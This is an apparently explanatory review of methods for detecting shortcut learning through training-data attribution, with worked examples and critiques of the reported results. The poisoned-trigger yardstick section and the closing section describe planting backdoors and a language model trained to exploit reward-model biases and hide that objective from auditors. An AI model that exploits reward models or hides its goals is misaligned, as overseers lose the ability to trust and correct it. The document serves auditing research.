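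Even a correct warning wouldn't identify the shortcut, which the engineer needs to know to repair the training data. Some newer methods are meant to produce a description that a person can check. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the stretches of sound that best explain a model's decisions, have other models caption them, and use a language model to list the concepts that recur. In tests with controlled shortcuts, the list exposed a model that relied on laughter to recognise applause, though a person still has to decide whether laughter is a legitimate clue.

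Once a candidate shortcut has been named, researchers can check whether the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses training examples that contain a suspected cue but have a label that contradicts it. If a phrase usually appears in positive reviews, the relevant examples are negative reviews with that phrase. The method then tests whether the model classifies these reviews as positive more often than reviews in a control group without the phrase. The check works only if the training data contain such exceptions.

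## Highlighting the part of a training example that mattered

A reader shown a whole training example, such as a film review that can contain hundreds of words, still has to work out which of its features made it relevant. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2022) proposes training-feature attribution, which highlights the words in a training example that account for its influence.

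### Scoring the features of a training example

To make an ordinary heatmap, one calculates how the model's output for the query would change if each pixel or word of the query changed slightly. Training-feature attribution applies the same calculation to the influence score and to the training example. If $I(x_t, x_i)$ is the influence of training example $x_i$ on query $x_t$, the feature scores are

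$$\nabla_{x_i} I(x_t, x_i),$$

with the trained model held fixed. For an image, this gives a score for each pixel value. For text, it gives scores for the numbers that represent each word, and one combines them into a single score per word. Koh and Liang had already calculated this gradient in 2017, but they used it to design harmful training images.

A small invented model shows what the scores mean. It computes the probability that a hand is from before puberty by applying the logistic function to the total 1 × bones + 3 × tag − 2. The query is an untagged young hand, with (bones, tag) = (1, 0). Its total is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, so the model gets it wrong. The training example is a tagged young hand, (1, 1), with a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

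To keep the algebra short, count only the two feature weights and leave out the Hessian. The influence is then the product of the two errors and the dot product of the two inputs, as in the birds-and-dogs calculation:

$$(0.27 - 1)(0.88 - 1)(1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1) \approx 0.09.$$

The gradient of this score is about 0.01 for the bones and −0.23 for the tag. A heatmap of the training image would therefore mark the tag, even though the query doesn't have one.

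The negative sign means the tag lowers this image's influence. The tag already lets the model get the image right, so the model learns little more about the bones by training on it. Without the tag, the model would give the image a probability of 0.27, and the image's influence on the query would rise to 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If a heatmap shows only the size of each score, the user can't tell whether a highlighted feature raised or lowered the influence.

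The scores also depend on the query. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows this with a training photograph that contains both a person and a dog. The highlighted region is the person when the query shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues present the scores for text as either heatmaps or word counts. Heatmaps suit patterns such as word overlap, which no single word expresses. For a word count, they take the training examples at the top and bottom of the ranking, pick the highest-scoring word from each, and list the most frequent of these words. They also tried finding shortcuts without the gradient, by training a logistic regression to tell the highest-ranked examples from the lowest-ranked by the words they contain, then listing the words with the largest weights.

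### Ratings in film reviews

In the first test, a BERT model classified reviews from the film site IMDB as positive or negative. Some reviews include a rating such as "8/10", which counts as a shortcut because the task is to infer the sentiment from the rest of the text. These ratings were already in the reviews, not planted for the test. The model trained on 5,000 reviews, and all 100 queries contained a rating.

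To confirm that the model used the ratings, Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed them and counted how many of the 100 predictions flipped. Deleting the rating flipped 9%. Replacing it with 10 minus the original, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34%. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 flipped 38%. Most predictions stayed the same even with the most misleading ratings, so the model relied on this shortcut much less than the X-ray models relied on their tags.

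Each method then produced five words per query, and the test measured how often those words included a number from 1 to 10. The table also gives results for HANS, the dataset of sentence pairs with complete word overlap. "Influence" here means relative influence, which limits the effect of outliers by dividing each score by the size of the change the training example causes in the model.

| Method | Film reviews: a number among the five words | HANS: top word appears in both sentences |
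|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Influence alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Gradient heatmap of the query | 64% | – |
| Integrated Gradients heatmap of the query | 78% | – |
| Influence with gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence with Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Influence with logistic regression | 48% | – |
| Nearest neighbours with gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Nearest neighbours with Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
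| Nearest neighbours with logistic regression | 99% | – |

The 0% for influence alone is weaker evidence against influence rankings than it seems, because they rank whole reviews, not words. Picking five words requires another rule, and the result may depend more on that rule than on the reviews.

The combinations scored between 48% and 99%, and two did worse than an Integrated Gradients heatmap of the query. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have no obvious way to pick the right combination. The results on HANS wouldn't have helped, because the best combination there, nearest neighbours with Integrated Gradients, was one of the worst on film reviews.

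The 99% figure also lacks a comparison with a normal model. Suppose a model ignores ratings and classifies reviews by their adjectives. The nearest neighbours of a positive review will still be mostly positive, and the most distant reviews will be mostly negative. Positive reviews contain more 8s and 9s than negative ones do, so a logistic regression that separates the two groups could well list those numbers. To find out, one could train a second model on reviews with the ratings deleted, then use it to rank the original reviews for the same 100 queries. If numbers still appeared in 90 of the lists, the 99% figure would be very weak evidence of what the first model relied on.

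Simple word statistics did better than the table might suggest. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used it to list five words for the whole training set, one of which was a number. They caution against a direct comparison, since training-feature attribution had the advantage that its queries all contained ratings. But someone reading those five words would have come across the ratings without choosing a query. They would then have to test whether the model used the ratings, because the statistic describes only the data.

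### Overlapping words in HANS

Word overlap is harder to highlight. A perfect heatmap of a HANS query would mark all the shared words, which wouldn't distinguish overlap from any other property of those words. MNLI training pairs, however, contain words that appear in only one of the two sentences, so highlights that fall on the shared words and skip the others point to overlap.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from HANS and, for those the model wrongly labelled "entailment", checked whether the top-scoring word in the retrieved training pairs appeared in both sentences. It did in 71.6% to 80.9% of cases with nearest neighbours, but in only 37.9% to 39.5% with influence. Influence without highlighting had reached 32.0%, so highlighting added just 6 to 8 points.

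The random figure of 16.7% is a weak baseline for these results. A method that retrieves pairs with high overlap will highlight shared words more often even if it picks the words at random, so a better baseline is a random word from the same pairs. However, differences in overlap can't easily explain why nearest neighbours beat influence. In the group's 2021 comparison, the ten top-ranked pairs had almost the same overlap under both methods once the influence scores were divided by gradient size. If that was also true here, most of the difference comes from which words the methods highlighted.

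A user would still have to interpret the highlights. One influential training pair consists of "The red oak tree" and "Red oak yeah". If "red" and "oak" are highlighted, she might think the model has learned something odd about trees. To recognize that the shortcut is word overlap, she has to look at several pairs and see that the highlighted words have nothing in common except that each appears in both texts of its pair.

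### Nine participants and a planted word

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could use the highlights to find a shortcut. They planted words in the film reviews that practically determined the label in the training set but were unreliable in a new test set of 500 reviews. For one of the three kinds of shortcut, they chose six common, neutral adjectives that each occurred in about 100 reviews.

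The participants were nine graduate students in natural language processing and machine learning. Their task was to identify the planted shortcut from the explanations.

| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, no highlights | 3.7% |
| Integrated Gradients heatmap of the query | 31.6% |
| Influential training reviews with highlights | 47.0% |

The participants were only partly blinded. They had to work out which words were suspicious, but they knew from the task that there was something to find. They were like an engineer who has already decided that her model has a fault, rather than one deciding whether to approve it. In that respect, they had an easier job than the blinded participants in the 200-person study.

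Even people with relevant training who knew that a shortcut existed almost never found it (3.7%) by reading influential reviews without highlights. This suggests that many participants' inexperience was not the only reason for the poor result for training examples in the 200-person study, although a planted adjective in a long review is probably harder to spot than a tag on a dog.

Most of the improvement came from having any highlights, since an ordinary heatmap of the query reached 31.6%. The further 15 points for highlighted training reviews are less certain because, if all nine people used both methods, that difference amounts to one or two of them succeeding instead of failing. Even with the best explanation, participants were wrong more than half the time.

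### Searching for shortcuts nobody had reported

The film ratings and HANS were known problems. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also applied their methods to two datasets without knowing what they would find, and they report new shortcuts in both.

The first dataset contained about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had shown that models trained on such data tend to rate tweets in African-American English as more toxic. The researchers therefore suspected a bias, but they didn't know which words were responsible for it. They trained a model on 5,000 tweets and started from tweets it misclassified.

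Reading the influential training tweets didn't help. The ones for correct predictions seemed different from the ones for mistakes, but the researchers couldn't say what was wrong. They then counted the highest-scoring words, leaving out words on a list of known hate-speech terms. For heatmaps of the queries, the count gave the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". For training-feature attribution, it gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

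To check these lists, they replaced each word or punctuation mark with a blank and counted how many predictions changed. Blanking a random word changed 1.8% of predictions on average.

| Blanked word or mark | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| the | 12.7% |
| is | 12.5% |
| full stop | 12.1% |
| colon | 11.1% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| & | 7.1% |
| trash | 5.0% |

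Every item on the lists affected the model more than a random word did, so the methods had identified features that the model used. But these features may not all be shortcuts. "White trash" is an insult, so the model had some reason to associate those two words with toxicity. "You" can also be a fair clue, since it often distinguishes an attack on the reader from a general remark. The punctuation marks are harder to justify as clues, but heatmaps of the queries had already revealed three of them, or four counting "@", without using any training examples.

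The second dataset was BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about short passages. For the questions that their model got wrong, the researchers read the most influential training examples and noticed that these often had the same form as the query. For example, the top example for "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?" For each query that contained the word "same", they then trained a logistic regression to separate the ten most influential examples from the ten least influential. For half of these queries, "same" was among the ten words with the largest weights.

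Rewording the questions confirmed the pattern. Rephrasing "Is X the same as Y?" as "Is X and Y the same?" shouldn't change any answers, but it changed 10% of them. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the model might be using the form of the question in a way that doesn't follow the question's meaning. The 10% supports this, but the 23% could be explained at least as well by a model that ignored the wording and answered from the topic or the passage alone, since it would also give the same answer to opposite questions. The researchers acknowledge that this form of question isn't associated with a particular answer in the data, so it doesn't meet their definition of a shortcut. BoolQ also gives little support to highlighting in particular, because they first noticed the pattern by reading whole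 training examples.

### Patches on dogs and sheep

Pixels are harder to work with than words because a single pixel means little without its neighbours. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* adapts the method to images, measuring influence by the cosine between the gradients of the query and the training example. This measure had matched classes almost perfectly in tests by Hanawa and colleagues. The paper also reports trying influence functions, but the top-ranked images were often outliers. The adapted method smooths each heatmap with SmoothGrad.

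The researchers checked the highlights by training on them. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 queries, they took the 20 most helpful images from a set the network hadn't yet seen. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of each image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and took one training step on the result. The query's loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% of pixels and 0.218 for the whole image. The highlighted pixels did significantly better than random ones at every level from 10% to 60%.

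The changes in loss are erratic, though. Keeping 20% of the pixels lowered the loss by only 0.078, less than keeping 10% did, and keeping a random 20% raised it. This may be because an image that is mostly a flat average looks unlike anything the network has trained on. The check supports the ordering of the pixels more than the size of any one effect.

In their CIFAR-10 test with patched ships as queries, the researchers added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the training images of dogs. The only other classes were ships and automobiles. The researchers trained a new network for each of 17 shares of patched dogs, from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks soon mistook ships with the square for dogs, because no ship had the square in training. They still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

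For each share, they took five ships with the square and found the ten most harmful training images for each, meaning those that pushed the prediction hardest away from "ship". They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image and measured what proportion fell inside the square. The paper plots this proportion as a rising curve but doesn't state the values.

The size of the square limits how high the curve can go. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102 pixels. A 5 × 5 square has 25 pixels, so it can make up at most about 25% of the top 10%. A low figure could therefore be close to the best possible result.

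The curve may also rise because more of the top-ranked images are patched dogs, even if the highlighting is no better. Suppose that 30% of the top pixels fall inside the square in any patched image, and 2% fall in that corner in an unpatched one. If four of the ten most harmful images have the square, the average is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 2 = 13.2%. If all ten have it, the average is 30%. Reporting the proportion for patched images alone would separate the two effects.

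The distinction matters because a coloured square is eye-catching, and heatmaps may mark eye-catching things whether or not they help with the task. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question the common assumption that a feature marked as important must contain information about the label, and conclude that salience drives the explanations. They studied explanations of machine-learning models in general, not training-feature attribution, but both use the same kind of gradient. A control network trained with the square equally common in every class would help here too, because its highlights on the square would not be evidence of a shortcut.

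A second test in the same paper used queries without the shortcut. The researchers added a red square to training photographs of sheep but not of cows. The network then often mistook sheep in the unaltered test photographs for cows.

They show the explanations for one of these mistakes. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that marks the regions of the query behind a prediction, highlighted the sheep. It couldn't mark the square because the query didn't have one. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the heatmaps of those images fell mainly on the square. Similarly, in the invented example, the tag dominated the scores of a training image although the hand in the query had no tag.

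Of the results on highlighting, this one comes closest to helping a person who doesn't suspect a shortcut, because she would only need to ask about a mistake. But it is a single illustration, and a red square that appears on one sheep after another is easy to notice without highlights. Highlights would be more useful for a faint mark. They might not help with a blurred background, since heatmaps of X-rays did badly on blur.

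### Which queries to start from

Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend running the attribution methods on a validation set and looking for features that come up unusually often. The set can be an ordinary held-out sample or a small collection of deliberately difficult cases. They call constructing a useful set "the biggest challenge" for approaches of this kind. In the tests on film ratings and HANS, they did this by choosing queries they knew contained the shortcut.

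Starting from the model's mistakes, as in the tweet and BoolQ tests, requires correct labels but doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut. It works only if the validation set includes enough cases in which the shortcut fails. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 X-rays from the hospital that tags its images. The model gets 50 of them wrong for ordinary reasons and two because someone forgot the tag. The tag then accounts for 2 of the 52 mistakes, or about 4%, and could easily be missed in a count of the most common features. If she adds 100 untagged X-rays of young hands from another hospital and the model gets 80 of them wrong, the tag accounts for 82 of at least 132 mistakes, or up to 62%.

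A table of accuracy by class would show the same failure on young hands, but not its cause. If the result for the sheep also holds for X-rays, highlighted training images could show her the tag.

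## Automated searches that start without a suspected shortcut

A user can start from a model's mistakes without suspecting a particular shortcut, but she then has to work out which mistakes share a cause. For example, 132 misread X-rays may result from several unrelated faults. A program could group the mistakes by cause, using the training data behind each prediction.

### Grouping mistakes by their training data

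In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) call a group of test examples a slice, and call a slice coherent if the model gets its members wrong for the same reason. For each test example, they calculate the influence of every training example and list the scores. They treat two mistakes as having the same reason if their lists are similar. Untagged young hands, for example, might all have large harmful scores for the same tagged images, while a hand the model misread because the X-ray was too dark would have a different list.

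The lists are unwieldy, since a model trained on 12,282 X-rays needs 12,282 scores per test image. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the inverse Hessian with a small number of directions in parameter space, usually 100, so that $H^{-1} \approx M \lambda^{-1} M^{\top}$. The columns of $M$ are the directions, and $\lambda$ holds the curvature of the loss along each one. The influence embedding of an example is then

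$$\mu(x) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^{\top} \nabla \ell(x),$$

and the dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. (They leave out the minus sign, so a positive score marks a helpful training example.) Suppose there is only one direction, with a curvature of 4, and the two gradients along it are 6 and 4. The embeddings are 6/2 = 3 and 4/2 = 2, and their product is 6, the same as 6 × 4 / 4.

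Wang and colleagues prove that test examples with nearby embeddings also have similar lists, so a program can group the embeddings instead of the lists. They use K-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. A user may not know how many groups to ask for, so a second version keeps splitting the test set until it finds groups that meet the user's thresholds for size and inaccuracy.

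To look for the cause of a slice's errors, the program sums the embeddings of the slice's members and finds the training examples whose embeddings have the most negative dot product with that sum. These examples, called the slice's opponents, do the most harm to the model's performance on the slice as a whole.

The algebra from the birds-and-dogs test also shows which mistakes are grouped together. If influence is calculated from only the last layer and without the Hessian, two examples are close when the network represents them similarly and they have the same true label and the same predicted label. A slice may therefore be little more than one cell in a table of true against predicted labels, such as late puberty predicted as early puberty, which a user could look up without calculating influence.

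### Results on planted errors

Wang and colleagues tested the method on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models whose training data other researchers had altered to cause errors in a known group of test examples. Some groups are rare in training, some have a planted correlation, and some have wrong labels. The table gives the share of the top ten examples in the discovered slice that belong to the known group. Domino, the comparison method, groups examples using embeddings from a separate model that links images and text.

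| Data | Cause of the errors | Influence embeddings | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Planted correlation | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Medical images | Planted correlation | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Brain recordings | Planted correlation | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Natural images | Rare group | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Medical images | Rare group | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Brain recordings | Rare group | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | Wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.60 |
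| Medical images | Wrong labels | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Brain recordings | Wrong labels | 0.81 | 0.90 |

For planted correlations, about six of the ten examples come from the right group, so a person looking at them would have to notice what those six share while ignoring the other four. The method scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher than Domino on these correlations. It did better on wrong labels, averaging 0.74, compared with 0.61 for correlations.

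SpotCheck is a set of artificial images in which a model has to detect whether a square is present. The researchers make the model fail on images with certain properties, such as a particular background. Influence embeddings found 91% of these planted blind spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but the false discovery rate also rose, from 7% to 15%. False discoveries are a particular problem for someone who has no shortcut in mind, because she may invent an explanation for a group of images that has none.

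### Tags, stripes and blur again

Wang and colleagues also returned to the hand X-rays. They added a tag, stripes or blur to every training image from the class for early or middle puberty, trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data, and left the test images unaltered. The program searched for slices of at least 25 images with an accuracy of 40% or less.

The search found two slices for each of the three shortcuts. The less accurate slice consisted mainly of hands from the altered class, which a table of accuracy by class would also have shown. The opponents are more informative, because about 80% of the top 50 opponents were training images with the planted shortcut.

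Every training image from that class had the shortcut, so this figure can't separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the class. The figure is still unexpected, because training images normally help the model recognise others of the same class. In the ImageNet test described below, for example, the opponents of misclassified sidewinder images were images of horned vipers.

The Hessian can reverse this pattern when there is a shortcut. Suppose a linear model has one weight for the bones and one for the tag, and the Hessian is

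$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Extra emphasis on a tagged training image with features (1, 1) shifts the two weights in proportion to

$$H^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.67 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight for the tag rises and the weight for the bones falls, so an untagged hand of the same class, with features (1, 0), gets a lower score for its true class. This makes the tagged image its opponent. A large share of same-class opponents could therefore be a warning sign on its own, but Wang and colleagues don't report the share for a normal model, which is needed to judge whether 80% is large.

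Like any search that starts from mistakes, the method can find a kind of error only if the validation set includes it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Here the untagged test images provided such errors.

### Comparing two ways of training

Comparing two training procedures can reveal a shortcut, even one that gives the right answers, if only one procedure leads the model to use it. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained with two procedures on the same training set and looks for differences in how they use the training examples.

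Their tool is the datamodel, a simple formula that predicts how a model will do on one test example from the list of training examples it learned from. Let $S'$ be a subset of the training set. The prediction is

$$f(x, S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_{x,i},$$

where $f(x, S')$ measures how clearly a model trained on $S'$ favours the correct class for $x$, and $\theta_{x,i}$ is the weight of training example $i$. If three training images have weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, a model trained on only the first and third should score 0.4. To find the weights, the researchers train many models on random subsets, record each model's score on $x$, and fit a linear regression. The weights resemble influence scores, but they come from actual retraining.

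The comparison then goes as follows.

1. Calculate a datamodel for every test example under each procedure, and scale it to length 1. Call the two results $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$.
2. Remove the part of the first that points in the same direction as the second. The remainder is $\theta^{(1)} - (\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)})\,\theta^{(2)}$.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the remainders vary most. Each direction is a set of weights on the training examples.
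4. For each direction, collect the test examples whose remainders match it best, and have a person look for a common feature.
5. Add that feature to other images and measure whether it changes the predictions of one procedure's models more than the other's.

Suppose two training images have weights (0.6, 0.8) under the first procedure and (1, 0) under the second. The overlap is 0.6, so the remainder is (0, 0.8). Only the second image still has weight, because only the first procedure relies on it.

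Shah and colleagues made three comparisons and named two cues in each. Data augmentation means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, and pre-training means training the model on ImageNet first.

| Cue added to images | Label | Change in confidence, procedure that relied more on the cue | Change in confidence, other procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +11% (with augmentation) | +1% |
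| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% (with augmentation) | +2% |
| Yellow square | Land bird | +12% (without pre-training) | −4% |
| Human face | Land bird | +4% (with pre-training) | −1% |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% (smaller steps, larger batches) | +9% |
| Two rectangles | Truck | +7% (smaller steps, larger batches) | +2% |

The effect sizes vary within the paper. For the spider web, Shah and colleagues also report increases of 13% and 15%, perhaps for edits of different strength. But the direction of the difference is consistent, and the edits are evidence that the models respond to the named cues. The evidence is weakest for the black-and-white patch, which had a considerable effect under both procedures.

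The search found similar directions when it used only test examples on which both procedures gave the same prediction. This is an advantage over methods that group mistakes, because a tagged hand can contribute to the search even when both models label it correctly.

However, step 2 removes anything the two procedures have in common. If both rely equally on a hospital tag, their datamodels will be nearly parallel for tagged hands, and almost none of the tag's effect will remain. The engineer would need a second procedure that weakens the shortcut, such as one that crops the edges of the X-rays. She might choose it by chance, but suspecting the tags would help.

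All six cues occurred naturally, so nobody knows how many others the method missed. A planted shortcut would provide one known cue for the method to find. Training enough models to fit the datamodels also takes a lot of compute, although Shah and colleagues obtained similar results with a tenth as many models.

### Searching the text instead of the influence scores

*UNMASK* describes an automated search for shortcuts in text, which doesn't use training-point rankings. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program runs the code on a sample of the training data and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the sample.

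The next stage tests whether the classifier relies on each pattern. After the check on examples with contradicting labels, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model reviews the edits. If the classifier is significantly less confident in the linked label on the edited texts, the pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses.

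On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset from the influence tests, the search selected ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar language model, relied on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with one label. Its odds ratio was 10, which means that if the odds of that label are 1 to 2 without the pattern, they are 5 to 1 with it. Neither model relied on this pattern, so a search that used only the statistics would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut they used.

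The reported tests used natural datasets with known biases, not planted shortcuts. This makes the success on MNLI hard to interpret, because papers about word overlap and negation in MNLI have been public for years, and the language model that proposed the patterns was quite possibly trained on them. If so, the answer was available to the model from the start, as it was to the researchers in the early influence tests. Planting an arbitrary word as the shortcut would have removed this doubt.

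One dataset of online comments has annotations for eight identity groups, whose names a classifier may wrongly associate with toxic language. The search found patterns for six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search ranked single words by their association with the label, and its top ten words were all insults.

As a negative control, the researchers ran the search on film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" are legitimate clues. It found patterns linked to the labels, and 13 of them, across two datasets, occurred often enough to test. The editing test did not show that the classifiers relied on any of the 13. Presumably an edit that keeps the sentiment replaces one positive word with another, which is unlikely to change the classifier's answer.

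The search can propose only what a line of code can detect. The paper lists topic and style among the shortcuts it can't find.

### Rankings that change between training runs

Influence embeddings are computed from one trained model. If the engineer trained the same network again, the program might group the mistakes differently and attribute them to different training images.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much rankings of training images change when a network is retrained with a different random starting point, a different order of training data, or a different batch size. They trained small networks on about 1,000 images to tell apart two handwritten characters, and ranked the training images for each of 200 queries. The table shows how much of the top tenth of the ranking stayed the same on MNIST digits. Two random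 rankings would share 10% of their top tenth.

| Method | New starting point | New data order | Both changed, one model each | Both changed, averages over 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one example and retraining | 18.8% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| Influence functions | 26.1% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 55.8% | 78.6% | 62.4% | 81.7% |
| Representer points | 62.5% | 84.1% | 67.5% | 93.5% |

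Influence functions are supposed to estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining. They did badly, but so did measuring that effect directly. Removing one image among 1,000 changes the model so little that random variation can easily hide the effect. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that single-example removal is a poor standard for judging the other methods. They recommend averaging the scores over many models, which made most rankings much more stable but didn't help influence functions.

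Later work by Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), *f-INE*, supports the finding and offers a different remedy. They trained a network on digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One image had high influence when the network saw it earlier and much lower influence when it saw it later. They propose measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish training with it from training without it, given the usual variation between runs. Their method estimates this from a single run.

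*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats variation between training runs as part of what influence should measure. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Which example is more influential depends on whether influence means an effect on the average or on the spread.

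By contrast, *MathaMAGICal* (2026) fixes the starting point and data order, so that its scores describe one training run and can be checked by retraining. This suits an engineer who wants to understand the model she has. If she plans to remove the highest-ranked images and train a new model from a new starting point, she needs scores that hold across runs.

For finding shortcuts, it may not matter if individual images change rank between training runs. Suppose 500 X-rays have the tag, and each run puts a random 50 of them at the top of its list. The top 50 from two runs would share only about five images, but all the images in both would have the tag.

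*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports modest evidence that rankings of groups are more stable than rankings of individual examples. The researchers studied models for tabular data trained on artificial tasks, and compared rankings across random seeds and checkpoints. When they grouped the tasks by the mechanism that generated them, a stability score rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence and from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn. They caution that two methods can each be stable and still disagree.

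### Poisoned examples as a yardstick

A stable ranking isn't necessarily right, since a method that always returned the same images, whatever the model, would be perfectly stable. Karthikeyan and Søgaard therefore propose testing whether a method finds poisoned training examples. They added a small trigger to 100 training images of a 0 and relabelled them as 1s, so that the model would learn to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1. For 100 new 0s with the trigger, they checked whether the poisoned images had more influence on average than clean 0s and clean 1s.

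On MNIST, all the methods passed once the researchers averaged the scores over 20 models. On CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, only TracIn and the cosine between gradients did. The paper's introduction lists the cosine among the failures, but the detailed results list it as a success. Representer points failed on the letters even though they were among the most stable methods.

This design avoids a weakness of the birds-and-dogs test. The clean 1s have the same label as the poisoned images but no trigger, so the label's influence can differ from the trigger's. But the poisoned images are also 0s labelled as 1s, like the queries. A group of mislabelled 0s without the trigger would be a good control, because they might have just as much influence. Every query also contained the trigger, so the design tests whether the explanations can provide evidence of a shortcut, not whether they can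 discover one.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard also object to Hanawa and colleagues' check of whether the top-ranked example belongs to the predicted class. A model that learns to recognise cats also learns from pictures without cats, so the most influential example can legitimately come from another class. The same objection applies to the identical class metric from the X-ray experiment.

### Naming the common feature and judging it

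After a program forms a group, someone has to name what its members share, and Wang and colleagues leave this step to the user. On ImageNet, one of their slices contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. They looked at its opponents, saw a clock hand in each, and concluded that the model confuses clock hands with snakes. For simplicity, they took the opponents from the test set, so the model hadn't learned from these images. In a set of news articles, they found 45 business stories that the model had labelled "world" and suggested that it might be reacting to the names of countries. They didn't test this, although one could delete the names and see whether the predictions change.

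A program can also suggest names for the groups. Shah and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to caption two of theirs. It proposed "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for the yellow birds, and "florists", "florist" and "faces" for the birds with people in the background. Someone who relied on "florist" might have tested flowers instead of people and found nothing.

The feature may not be visible in the influential examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. The most influential examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. Someone looking for what these examples have in common could therefore name the wrong feature.

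The investigator then has to decide whether the feature is spurious. A spider web is not part of a spider, but the yellow dots Shah and colleagues found are on the salamander's skin. Their editing test shows that a model responds to the dots, but the dots may be a good way to recognise some salamanders.

*UNMASK* automates much of this judgement by asking a language model for patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, and by requiring edits to preserve the correct label, which 94 of 100 accepted edits did in an audit. This works best where the correct label follows from the text, as with sentence pairs. An X-ray tag can be harder to judge. A tag from a clinic that treats the most severe arthritis carries real information about patients at that hospital but may mean nothing at another, and the engineer would have to ask the hospital where the tag came from.

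## Language models with planted behaviours and auditors who can search the training data

The models in the earlier tests chose from a short list of labels, so a planted shortcut always pushed them towards one of those labels. A language model that writes free text can have other kinds of faults, such as flattering its users or giving harmful advice only when a certain phrase appears. Researchers have planted such behaviours and asked auditors to find them, sometimes giving them access to the training data.

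### A hidden objective taught through documents

Several later studies build on an audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted behaviour concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to write high-scoring ones. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which reuses a copy of the model, the original learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, including that they favour recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training then taught the model to hide these claims.

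Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the model without telling them its hidden objective, and three found it. The teams did far better than the blinded participants in the 200-person image study, but they had an easier start because they knew the model had some fault and the 52 planted claims gave them many chances to come across one. If each claim affected 1% of conversations independently, a single conversation would show at least one of them 41% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 0.41$). The auditor would then have to work out what connects behaviours as different as putting chocolate in a soup and an odd habit in computer code.

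The number of successful teams doesn't show how much the training data helped. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a follow-up in which AI agents played the same game, reports that semantic search of the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internals were both key to winning. Semantic search finds texts that are close in meaning to a phrase, even if they share no words with it. This is good evidence that the data contained usable clues, though only for one planted objective.

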